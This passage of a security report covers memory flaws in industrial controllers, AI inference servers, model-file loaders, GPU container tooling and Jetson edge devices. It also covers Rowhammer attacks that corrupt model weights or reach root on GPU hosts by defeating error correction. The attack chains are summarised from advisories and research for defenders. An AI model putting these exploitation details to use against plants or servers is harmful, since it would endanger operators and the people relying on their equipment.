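| NUCLEUS:13 | 2021 | Nucleus NET | 13 |

Not all of these flaws are memory errors, and many can only crash a device, but they are hard to trace. Forescout's *AMNESIA:33* points out that the open-source stacks exist in several variants, which different vendors use in their own products. Plant staff who search their inventory for "picoTCP" will probably find nothing, because the label on the device names only the manufacturer.

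In 2016 someone found a buffer overflow in the part of IPnet that looks up internet names. It had no CVE number until Forescout found it independently in 2021. Manufacturers then checked their products, and the resulting advisories covered products including Siemens gas turbines, which generate electricity. A flaw shared by many turbines could lead to a common-cause failure.

In September 2026, CISA (2026) announced an advisory on NetStaX, a ready-made implementation of the industrial protocol EtherNet/IP that device makers can build into their products. According to GajShield's *CVE-2026-78012*, the flaw is another stack-based buffer overflow that attackers can exploit without logging in, and it has a score of 9.8. The supplier, Pyramid Solutions, reported it to CISA. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-78012* describes a fix that adds two size checks and clarifies the documentation on how packet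 and buffer sizes relate. This suggests that the overflow depends partly on the sizes each device maker chose, so only some products that use NetStaX may be vulnerable.

Later that month CISA published two advisories on lwIP, an open-source stack in many embedded devices. One of the flaws can lead to code execution. Trout Software's *ICS Security Advisories* notes that the fix is a change to the source code, which operators cannot install on a controller. Operators have to wait for the manufacturer to release new firmware.

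### A 2017 patch and the controllers still without it

Sometimes a manufacturer fixes a flaw quickly and vulnerable controllers stay in use anyway. The MicroLogix 1400 is a small PLC from the American company Rockwell Automation, common in water systems and food production. Rockwell Automation's *MicroLogix 1400 Modbus TCP Buffer Overflow Denial of Service* (December 2017) disclosed CVE-2017-16740, which Thiago Alves of the University of Alabama in Huntsville had reported. The flaw is in how the controller handles Modbus TCP, a widely used industrial protocol. Anyone who can reach that service can, without a password, make it stop responding and may cause the whole controller to fault. Firmware version 21.003 fixes the flaw, and plants that don't need Modbus TCP can turn it off.

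Rockwell and CISA differ on how severe this flaw is. Rockwell describes only a denial of service. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Allen-Bradley MicroLogix 1400 Controllers* adds that the flaw "may allow remote code execution", but the advisory's score of 8.6 is based on a loss of availability, with no access to data or control. The two advisories show that an attacker can stop the controller, but not that they can take it over.

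On 3 August 2026, Forescout (2026) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 4,407 Rockwell controllers that anyone online could reach through EtherNet/IP, 65% of them in the United States. About half (2,224) were MicroLogix 1400s, and another 349 were older MicroLogix 1100s, which Rockwell discontinued in 2022 and no longer patches. More than 70% of the American devices were on mobile phone networks, which is consistent with water utilities' discovery that summer of modems they had no record of.

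Rockwell told customers to take controllers off the internet in 2018, 2024 and 2026, and warnings have had some effect. The number of exposed controllers fell 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, though it had risen slightly by August.

Forescout also looked at 22 exposed controllers in cities where attackers had hit water systems in July 2026. Judging by their firmware versions, 19 (86%) still had the 2017 flaw, more than eight years after the patch. That percentage shouldn't be applied to all MicroLogix controllers, because 15 of the 22 had adjacent network addresses and largely the same firmware, so they probably belong to one operator. Forescout also could not confirm that Modbus TCP was on, and attackers can't reach the flaw without it.

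### How many advisories concern memory errors, and how long patches take

SOCRadar's *CISA Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Advisories Recap for 2025* (2025) ranks the types of weakness in CISA's industrial advisories for 2024 and 2025. Three of the top five are memory errors. Out-of-bounds reads and out-of-bounds writes each appear 57 times, and stack-based buffer overflows 42 times. Improper input validation, a broad category that can include a missing length check, ranks first with 73.

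These figures count how often each type appears, and one advisory can contain several types. If each of the 156 memory errors came from a different advisory, they would account for about 17% of the roughly 900 advisories in those two years. The share would be lower if some advisories contained more than one of these errors, and higher if it included memory errors outside the top five, such as use-after-free. Memory errors are therefore a large group but probably a minority of what CISA reports about industrial products.

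CISA's advisories also cover a shrinking share of industrial flaws. Forescout found that only 22% of the flaws that vendors and national response teams published in 2025 had a CISA advisory, down from 58% in 2024, so a plant that follows only CISA would miss most of them.

Patch delay is better documented in individual cases than in averages. Forescout reported two flaws in Schneider Electric's Modicon controllers in April and July 2022, and the manufacturer published advisories in January 2023, nine and six months later. The advisory for the gas turbine flaw took about five years, and some MicroLogix controllers have had no update available for more than eight years. These cases became known because they were slow, so the typical delay is probably shorter. They do show that publishing a fix does not limit how long a flaw stays in service.

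### Attacks that needed no memory flaw

Many security specialists doubt that memory flaws in controllers deserve priority, because attackers rarely need one to disrupt a controller. Common industrial protocols were designed when only trusted machines shared the network. A basic Modbus request to change a value has no password field and consists mainly of the device's number, a code for the operation, an address and the new value.

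Attackers have targeted controllers exposed to the internet. The hacktivist group GhostSec wrote zeros to all the Modbus registers (the numbered slots that hold a controller's values) on an exposed Modicon PLC at a Nicaraguan internet provider. After the 2023 attack on the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, Microsoft identified a controller as the likely target. It was connected to the internet with a control port open, which could have let outsiders reprogram it.

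In the largest recent case, attackers locked water utilities out of their own controllers in July 2026. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that the targets were internet-facing MicroLogix controllers, and that at least one organisation found altered control programs after noticing that the logic differed between its sites. The reported effects included flooding. Forescout concluded that attackers could have caused all the publicly described effects without exploiting a software flaw. Sai Molige, a senior manager of threat hunting at the company, said in CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems* that the speed and scale pointed to mass scanning. Molige added that the company had not confirmed how the attackers got in. The 2017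 flaw is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it has not been ruled out.

EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) reports that attackers had verifiably used only 29 (1.3%) of the 2,203 industrial flaws with high or critical scores in 2024 and 2025. Only one flaw in Rockwell's controllers is known to have been exploited, and it lies in how they verify engineering software, not in how they handle memory.

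However, the 1.3% is the share of flaws that attackers use. It doesn't measure how many attacks rely on flaws, which is what the objection concerns, because a single flaw can be used in hundreds of attacks. The number of confirmed cases is also a minimum, because plants often don't investigate why a controller stopped. The Polish heat plant, for example, first blamed its contractors.

Attackers have also used memory flaws in industrial equipment. SOCRadar reports that in 2025 they exploited a stack-based buffer overflow in Cisco's network software, which also runs on Rockwell's Stratix industrial switches. They already had administrator passwords. In 2017, attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant used the ordinary engineering protocol to load malware called TRITON into the safety controllers. They then used a memory flaw in the firmware to gain full control of the device. The safety controllers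 shut the plant down, which exposed the attack. In both cases, the attackers used the memory flaw to extend access they had gained in other ways.

### What code execution adds

Forescout accepts that abusing protocols is easier than running code on a controller, but argues that running code gives an attacker more reach and finer control. Wetzels (2023) sets out this argument in detail in *Deep Lateral Movement in OT Networks*, written for the company.

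Many plants connect sensitive equipment through a narrow link, and running code on a controller can help an attacker reach that equipment. For example, a process controller and a safety controller may exchange only a few fixed values over a direct cable. An attacker who can only send valid commands to the process controller can influence only those values, but one who runs code on it can send any data the cable will carry, including malformed messages that exploit a flaw in the safety controller. Plants often treat such links as secure and don't monitor them. According to Wetzels, official standards and vendors' guidance also tend to treat these links as secure and leave them unmonitored.

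Finer control matters because a controller can reject a valid command. Suppose the tank's PLC firmware rejects any set point above 2,500 mm, and staff can change that limit only with a cable plugged into the device. A remote attacker then can't raise the level above 2,500 mm without running code on the PLC to bypass the check. Wetzels gives a similar example from the grid. The communication module of a solar inverter typically lets a remote user read the inverter's status and perhaps schedule disconnections. To change the voltage or frequency of the inverter's output, an attacker would need to run code on the processor that controls the power electronics.

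*Deep Lateral Movement in OT Networks* summarises a laboratory model of a movable bridge's controls, which Forescout built to demonstrate both advantages. The model used controllers from WAGO, Schneider Electric and Rockwell, arranged so that an outsider had no direct route to the most important ones or to the safety system. The aim was to close the bridge at full speed with its safety functions disabled, which an operator's screen normally doesn't allow. The moving span could then strike its bearings, or an emergency stop at that speed could damage the structure. The researchers moved from one controller to the next until they could override the safety system.

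The attack began with the Nucleus username flaw, which gave access to the WAGO device. The next step relied on a weak login scheme in the Schneider controller and an undocumented command that writes directly to its memory. That command is a design weakness, since the controller works as its makers intended. Removing every buffer overflow would have blocked the route at the WAGO device, but anyone who reached the Schneider controller another way could still have attacked it.

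The study shows that experts who know the installation can carry out such an attack in a laboratory. It provides little evidence of how often attackers would try. *Industrial Ouroboros* (2025), a research paper on movement between controllers, finds little evidence of it in past attacks. Attackers have moved to a PLC, but hardly ever through one to something else. The 2023 report itself states that, for most readers, these issues "should likely not be near the top of your priority list".

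Forescout now thinks plants should reconsider that advice, partly because AI helped it adapt the Nucleus attack to a second WAGO model, though only with a lot of expert guidance. The argument for finer control is also limited in the energy sector. An attacker might be able to unbalance a weak grid by disconnecting enough inverters at once, which a valid command may do, without altering their voltage. Code execution matters most where only a safety system or a firmware limit prevents physical damage, as on the bridge or in a chemical plant.

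For most operators, the first step against both kinds of attack is to take the controller off the public internet, which blocks direct attacks from there, whether they use a valid command or an overlong username. Passwords and authenticated protocols would stop many of the simple attacks but not an overflow that happens before login. A patch stops the overflow, but the controller still accepts commands from anyone on its network. Memory-safe programming languages can prevent new overflows but don't fix firmware already in use.

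## Memory flaws in the software that runs AI models

A trained AI model is mostly a large file of numbers, called weights. Several other programs work together to turn a camera image or a sensor reading into an answer using those weights. Much of this software is written in C or C++, so it is prone to the same memory errors as controller firmware. It changes much faster than firmware, because many of its users run it in data centres and can update it within days.

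### One image, six layers of software

Suppose a factory has an inspection server at level 3. A camera photographs each part on the production line and sends the image over the network to the server, which runs a model that detects cracks and labels the part "pass" or "reject". This process uses six layers of software, each of which accepts input that an attacker might control.

| Layer | Input from outside | What can go wrong |
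|---|---|---|
| Network interface | Requests of any length, in any number of pieces | A crash or overflow before any login |
| Inference server | Images, settings, names of models | Reads or writes outside the intended memory, error messages that reveal too much |
| Model file loader | Model files from a supplier or a public website | Hidden code runs, or false sizes corrupt memory |
| Numerical library | Arrays of numbers whose shape may depend on the request | A calculation runs past the end of an array |
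| Accelerator driver | Commands for the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic | An attacker gains control of the whole computer, because part of the driver runs in the kernel |
| Container, a package that holds a program and its files and limits its access to the host computer | Packaged software and its start-up settings | A program gets out of the container and onto the host |

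In the numerical library, the danger often comes from each layer relying on another to check the input. PyTorch, a widely used library, has a Python layer that defines which array shapes a function accepts, and C++ and GPU code that does the arithmetic. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the C++ and GPU code may be written on the assumption that an earlier layer has already checked the shape. The documentation for one PyTorch function limited the number of dimensions, but the C++ code did not enforce the limit. The researchers used a language model to search for such mismatches and found 31 new bugs, 26 of which PyTorch's maintainers have confirmed. Such a bug becomes a security problem if the inference server lets an outsider choose the array's shape.

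### Triton

Triton is a free inference server from NVIDIA. Companies run it in the cloud, on their own premises and on edge devices, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool*. A factory could therefore well use it for inspection.

In May 2025 researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, reported three flaws to NVIDIA that an attacker could combine to take over a Triton server. To avoid sending large images over the network, a client can put data in a shared area of memory and give Triton the area's name. Triton uses a private area of this kind to communicate with the process that runs Python models. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes an error message that revealed the private area's name. Triton also failed to check whether an area named by a client was private, so an outsider could read and change its internal data through ordinary requests.

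The attacker needed network access to the server but no login. *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of flaws run by the American non-profit MITRE, covers the out-of-bounds write in the chain. Its severity score is 8.1, and would be higher if the attack were less complex. NVIDIA fixed all three flaws in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025. Two days later CISA recorded no known exploitation, but that record does not cover the months that followed.

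Wiz did not publish the details of the final step, but other research supports the claim that attackers could run code. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. When combined with other flaws, the flaw lets an attacker without a login run code with full administrator rights.

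Version 25.07 also fixed two flaws in how Triton receives web requests. Triton reserved space on the call stack according to the number of pieces a request arrived in, and a client could make that number very large. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) explains how an engineer found both flaws in their first month at the security firm, starting with a standard code-scanning tool. At least one of the flaws had been in Triton for more than five years. Most of the affected functions do not require a login by default.

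Both flaws score 9.8, higher than the one in Wiz's chain. The engineer crashed the server but, despite further attempts, found no way to run code. The score reflects the worst plausible result, which nobody has publicly demonstrated for either flaw. A crash could still stop the inspection line if the factory requires a verdict before shipping parts.

NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for that August release lists nine flaws. Four could let an attacker run code, three could only stop the server, and two could only leak information. One upgrade fixed them all, but more flaws followed:

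- In September 2025 NVIDIA disclosed another way to corrupt the Python component's shared memory.
- Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server (May 2026)* (2026) lists eight flaws, including a way around the login.
- MITRE's *CVE-2026-24213* describes an out-of-bounds read in DALI, a component that prepares images and other data for the model.
- Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) warned in September 2026 of flaws in versions up to 26.06.

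A factory that upgraded to 25.07 and then left the server alone would therefore have been behind again within weeks.

### vLLM and llama.cpp

vLLM is an open-source engine for running large language models, including models that accept images and video. In February 2026 its developers disclosed a chain of two flaws, which again began with an error message. When vLLM received an invalid image, its reply included a memory address, which largely undid the protection of a shuffled memory layout. According to MITRE's *vLLM leaks a heap address when PIL throws an error* (2026), the leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

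The second flaw was a buffer overflow in a decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format, which vLLM got from other projects' video libraries. An attacker could send the server a link to a malicious video. When vLLM downloaded and decoded the video, the overflow could let the attacker run their own code. The address leak made this attack much more reliable.

The chain has a severity score of 9.8. A default installation of vLLM requires no login, and according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attack can work even when the operator has set up an access key. Mondoo, a security company, says servers that don't run a video model are not affected. The attack would therefore threaten a factory that uses vLLM to analyse video, but not one that uses it to search maintenance manuals. Version 0.14.1 fixes the problem. CISA recorded no exploitation the day after disclosure.

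The flaw also spread to products built on vLLM, much as the Nucleus flaws spread to controllers. In *CVE-2026-22778*, the software company Red Hat lists three of its AI products that the attack could affect and offers no suitable workaround. Red Hat issued eight updates for four product versions. A factory that bought its inspection system from an integrator might have to wait for the integrator to adopt one of these updates.

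llama.cpp is a C and C++ engine that runs language models on anything from a server to a small embedded device. It has an optional component, the RPC server, that divides a model among several computers. In April 2026 NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* described a flaw in how this component read messages. If one field was zero, it skipped all its length checks, and anyone who could connect to it could run code without a login. A working demonstration existed when the flaw became public, as GCVE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) notes.

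Another memory flaw in the same component became public on 26 November 2026, with a score of 9.8. The component again had a length check, but skipped it for messages requesting a copy of data into an empty array. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the fix, build 12,658, had come out two days earlier. Neither flaw affects a computer where the RPC server is off.

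Factories struggle to keep up with this software because it changes so quickly. Build 8,492 fixed the April flaw, so the project produced more than 4,000 builds in roughly eight months. The November flaw first appeared in build 11,450, so a factory that installed the April fix and then stopped updating never had it, but would have missed every other security fix since April. Because updates can add flaws as well as remove them, plants benefit from turning off functions they do not need.

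The main llama.cpp server, which answers users' requests, has had memory errors too. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a flaw from January 2026 with a severity score of 8.8. The server accepted a negative number for a value that should have been zero or more, and could then write outside the intended memory. No fix existed when the flaw was published, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026).

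### Getting out of a container

Many companies run inference servers in containers, partly to limit the damage if an attacker takes over a server. A container that needs a GPU must reach the host's driver, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit sets up this connection. In 2025 Wiz found a way to escape the container through the toolkit.

When a container started, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit ran a helper program on the host with full administrator rights, and the helper accepted settings from the container's own package. A malicious package could therefore make the helper load the attacker's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that the attack needed a container recipe of only three lines. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for its components in a place an attacker can control. Because this is not a memory flaw, rewriting the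 toolkit in a memory-safe language would not have prevented it.

CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, has a CVSS severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affects versions up to 1.17.7. Wiz reported it at Pwn2Own in May 2025, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 two months later. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the affected start-up step. CISA had recorded no exploitation when the flaw was disclosed.

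To use the flaw, an attacker has to get the host to start a malicious container, so whether the host is reachable from the internet doesn't matter. The risk is greatest in clouds where several customers run their own containers on one machine. A factory's inspection server normally doesn't run other customers' containers, but it may run packages from an outside supplier, and an attacker who tampered with one of these could take over the host. An attacker who had only taken over Triton inside a running container usually could not use this flaw, because the helper acts only when a container starts.

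Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and recommends adding a stronger one, such as a virtual machine. A virtual machine has its own operating system kernel, whereas ordinary containers share the host's.

### Why opening a model file can be dangerous

PyTorch models have traditionally been saved in pickle, a Python format that stores objects as instructions for rebuilding them. Those instructions can call functions, including ones that start programs. Opening a stranger's model could therefore run the stranger's code, even if the loader worked as intended. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch by default allows only a limited set of functions when it loads a file. Older installations, and programs that override the default, remain at risk.

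Safer formats such as safetensors and GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, store the weights as plain data with a description of their sizes. These files contain no instructions for the loader to carry out, but the loader still has to interpret the description, and a false one can cause a memory error.

A common error of this kind is an integer overflow. A computer typically stores a size as a 64-bit number, which can hold values up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Beyond that it starts again from zero, like a car's mileage counter. Suppose a file describes an array that needs 2⁶⁴ + 4,194,304 bytes, or about 18 billion gigabytes. The stored size is only the remainder:

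(2⁶⁴ + 4,194,304) mod 2⁶⁴ = 4,194,304 bytes, or 4 megabytes.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes an error in llama.cpp, where the calculation of an array's size could return 4 megabytes instead of exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The loader accepts 4 megabytes as a reasonable size and continues, but later steps use the array's full dimensions and write past the end of the allocated memory.

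Developers have found it hard to remove all of these flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes another integer overflow in llama.cpp's GGUF loader that remained because an earlier fix missed some places in the same file. Its severity score is 7.8, lower than those of the network flaws, because someone has to open a malicious file. In May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported several more flaws in both the C++ loader and a Python program that reads the same format.

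Safer formats also don't prevent tampering with the weights. Someone who can alter the file could change the weights so that an inspection model passes cracked parts, and the file would still load as valid. Some models are programs by design. Triton can run models written in Python, so anyone who can add such a model to the server can run code on it.

### Ordinary bugs are much more common

Most failures of inference software probably involve no attacker. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, studied public bug reports for five engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp. They began with 2,488 resolved reports from before December 2024 and took a random sample from each engine. Removing false alarms and reports with too little detail left 929 bugs. Two of the researchers classified these by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

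The examples in the last column apply their categories to the inspection server.

| Symptom | Bugs | Possible effect on the inspection line |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 603 | No verdicts until someone restarts the server |
| Unexpected output | 122 | Wrong or garbled verdicts |
| Failure of one function | 107 | The server runs but ignores a setting |
| Abnormal performance | 53 | Verdicts arrive after the part has moved on |
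| Hang | 35 | The server stops answering |
| Silent error | 12 | A faulty model runs without any warning |

The counts add up to 932 because some bugs had more than one symptom. More than a third did not involve a crash, so a monitor that only checks whether the server is running would miss many of them. In one case, llama.cpp converted a damaged model file into a new one without a warning.

Faults in the engines' functions, such as wrongly implemented algorithms, were the most common cause (41%), followed by incompatible hardware or software (29%) and configuration problems (23%). Liu and colleagues identify just four bugs as a possible source of memory corruption or security vulnerabilities. In these bugs, an engine released resources incorrectly.

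The true share of bugs that are security flaws may be higher than four in 929. People who find a security flaw usually report it privately, so it may never appear in a public bug list, and some of the 603 crashes may have had causes that an attacker could exploit. The study also covers only engines for language models, while factories mostly use smaller predictive models. It is better evidence of how inference software fails in daily use than of how often attackers could break in.

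### Edge devices in plants and vehicles

NVIDIA's Jetson modules are small computers with a built-in GPU, made for edge devices such as robots, cameras and vehicles. NVIDIA's March *Security Bulletin* (2026) tells users of Jetson and IGX, a related industrial line, to install new system software.

One of the flaws, scored 8.3, is an insecure default setting that can expose encrypted data or let an attacker tamper with data on devices that share a machine ID. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-24148* lists an industrial Jetson module among the affected products. Linux normally gives each computer its own ID, but a manufacturer that copies one prepared disk image onto a series of devices can end up with hundreds of identical IDs. The flaw could then become a common-cause failure.

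Another flaw from the same bulletin lets an attacker with physical access interfere with the start-up process and possibly run code. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24154* lists three generations of Jetson as affected. Because the attack requires physical access, it matters more for unguarded edge devices than for machines in a locked data centre, where the risk is small. A summary circulated by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, also mentions a less serious flaw, a security program that should have been disabled. According to AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory*, an October 2025 bulletin announced a fix for a flaw in how Jetson's boot firmware checks identity.

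These four Jetson flaws, none of which is described as a memory error, show how much an edge device depends on its whole system software, which a factory often cannot update itself. A robot maker typically adapts NVIDIA's software, adds its own programs and supplies the result as one image. A factory that installs NVIDIA's update directly may break the robot or lose the maker's support, so it has to wait for the maker's new image before it can start its own testing. As with network stacks in controllers, the factory may not know which inference engine the image contains.

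The AI computer's position in the network adds to the risk. The inspection server might download new models from a cloud service and send "reject" signals to a PLC, which connects it to both an outside network and the control network. An intruder who compromises it could steal data or models, as with an inference server in a data centre, and may also gain a path towards the machinery.

### What attackers have done so far

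As of early December 2026, no public incident shows an attacker reaching industrial equipment through an inference server. Attackers have exploited AI servers elsewhere, however. In April 2026 they began using a flaw in LMDeploy, an engine for running language models, less than 13 hours after its disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The LMDeploy flaw, which scored 7.5, let a user make the engine fetch an image from any address, including addresses on the private network behind it. It was not a memory error. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found that the attacker was using the flaw to look for other services, including a database. On a factory's inspection server, the same flaw might reveal machines that are not visible from the internet. Sysdig has seen attackers exploit critical flaws in AI infrastructure within hours, even in software with few users, but a plant may need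 weeks to install a patch.

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft observed on other exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different models. The intruders stole passwords and access keys, set up ways to get back in, and used the computers to mine cryptocurrency.

Such attackers can reach many AI systems. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, counted 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet, only 2% of which required a login at the web level. Some of the others may check users in a different way, and the total does not show how many belong to factories or utilities.

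Few plants run inference servers that outsiders can reach, which may partly explain the lack of known industrial cases. Attackers who want to disrupt a plant can also more easily target controllers that are directly exposed to the internet. As owners disconnect those controllers from the internet, AI servers connected to the control network will become more attractive targets.

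## Bit flips in the memory of AI processors

Memory can change even without a coding mistake like an unchecked username in a controller or a skipped length check in an inference server. A bit flip turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The cause may be a stray particle, a hot or ageing chip, or a program that deliberately disturbs the memory. A flip can easily hit one of a model's weights, and the effects range from none to making the model useless.

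### How reading one row disturbs the next

The main memory of a computer or graphics card (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware has to renew, or "refresh", every row at short intervals. For GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, the standard interval is at most 32 milliseconds.

To read data, the chip has to activate the whole row that contains it. Each activation makes the cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster, and many thousands of activations before the next refresh can drain a weak cell until its bit reads wrongly. Researchers first publicly reported this effect, called Rowhammer, in 2014. An attacker's program can use it to change data in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to access, just by reading its own data very quickly.

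*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found that on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes (GB) of GDDR6 memory, the weakest cell flipped after about 12,300 activations of one row. The paper's attack program could make almost 500,000 activations between two refreshes. Memory chips contain a defence that detects unusually frequent activations of a row and refreshes the neighbouring rows early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and the published attacks bypass it.

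Newer memory tends to be easier to disturb because its cells are smaller and closer together. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite thresholds of about 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for its successor DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type.

### From 0.5 to 32,768

Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary values, the weight is

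(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction / 1,024)

The weight 0.5 has sign 0, exponent 14 and fraction 0, which gives 2^(−1) × 1. In binary, 14 is 01110. If the first of those five bits flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping any other bit in the same weight changes its value much less.

| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
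| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01110 1000000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A unit in the factory's crack detector might have 1,000 inputs and normally produce a total of about 3. If the input for the damaged weight is 0.1, its contribution rises from 0.05 to about 3,277, far more than the other 999 combined. Units in the next layer receive this huge number and pass its effect on, so the detector's final output hardly depends on the image any more.

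Most bit flips do not change a network's final decision. A flip that changes a value from 0.5 to 0.5005 is smaller than the variations a network routinely tolerates. An image classifier also picks the category with the highest score, so a slightly different score rarely changes the result. And for any given image, many units output zero, so the weights applied to those outputs have no effect.

In the GPUHammer experiments, the damage depended on which bit flipped. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar hammered four banks, which are separately operated sections of the memory, for about 30 hours each and found eight flips. They tried four of these on five well-known image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, to about 0.1%, which is no better than random guessing among 1,000 categories. The other two hit fraction bits,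 and no model lost more than 0.1 points. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per model, each with the flip in a different weight, but for one of the harmful flips, eight attempts were enough on average.

The direction of a flip also matters. Any weight with an absolute value below 2 has a 0 as its highest exponent bit, so the damaging change is from 0 to 1. When Hu and colleagues hammered another A6000, 347 of 379 flips went in that direction. Other number formats offer no reliable protection. The same attack failed against 32-bit weights only because none of the few available flips fell on the right bit.

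### From a damaged model to the host computer

GPUHammer could damage a model only if the victim used the same GPU as the attacker and had switched off error correction. In spring 2026, three studies went further by flipping bits in page tables instead of weights.

Each program on a GPU has its own set of memory addresses, and the GPU looks up the real location of each address in a page table. A program can reach only the locations listed in its own table, which keeps programs apart. But the tables are stored in the same GPU memory as everything else, so a bit flip can change an entry to point to the wrong location. Researchers have used such entries to let an ordinary program rewrite its own page table, and then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. A GPU also exchanges data with its host, the computer it is installed in, so the attack could extend to the host.

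Accounts differ on how much control GDDRHammer gives an attacker over the host. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe their attack as the first to take over a whole system through Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. But Hu and colleagues report that GDDRHammer gained read and write access to all of the host's memory, in 63 seconds on average over 100 trials. They tested this by reading and overwriting a secret value belonging to another program on the host. An attacker with that access can take over the machine, although the test did not include opening an administrator session. According to the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' *GPU Memory Exploits*, a third attack, GeForge, did give an ordinary user a root shell, a command line with full administrator rights.

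Many computers have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the host memory that a device may access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in BIOS settings. GPUBreach also works when the IOMMU is on. It changes data that the GPU is allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver, running in the host's kernel, reads without proper checks. The false values cause an out-of-bounds write in the kernel, which leads to root access. The hardware fault thus exposes an ordinary memory-safety flaw, which NVIDIA could fix by making the driver check the data it receives from the GPU.

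Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000 cards and found bit flips on 16, so the single card in the GPUHammer study was not unusual. The rates ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Eight cards from NVIDIA's next generation, Ada, showed none.

### How error correction fails

All of these attacks required error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let memory repair or detect a small number of changed bits. In a simple version, the memory stores every bit four times, so a 0 becomes 0000.

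| Flips | Stored bits | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | Restores 0000, which is correct |
| 2 | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot tell which value is right |
| 3 | 0111 | "Repairs" the data to 1111, which is wrong, and raises no alarm |

Real codes need far less space but have the same weakness. They correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two, but may make the error worse when three flip. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from their tests in *GPUThor* that one byte of check bits appears to protect each block of 16 data bytes on the A6000.

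With the few flips of the earlier attacks, two almost never fell in the same block. If flips occur at random places, the expected number of pairs in a bank is about

n × (n − 1) / (2 × N)

where n is the number of flips and N the number of 16-byte blocks. GPUHammer produced two flips per bank on average, and a bank of the A6000 has about 8.4 million blocks, so the chance of a pair was about one in 8.4 million. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flips. An attack that causes 10,000 times as many flips should therefore produce about 100 million times as many pairs.

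GPUThor achieved an increase of that size. With ECC off, it caused about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The A5000 had the most, averaging 23,597 flips in each bank of 4.2 million blocks. The formula predicts about 265 pairs in the four banks tested, and the researchers found 306, as well as two blocks with three flips.

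The researchers could test the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the cloud provider did not allow it. Four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected by changing a fourth bit. A detected but uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. On average, the attack caused about one such crash per hour. Since recovery in a cloud data centre takes about 18 minutes, the GPU would be out of service for almost a quarter of the time.

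Double and triple flips both also led to root access on the host. The triple flip raised no alarm, so the attackers could then use the GPUBreach method, which works even with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops, which was long enough to take over a host whose IOMMU was off. Finding usable flips without setting off the alarm took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

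| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | ECC | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
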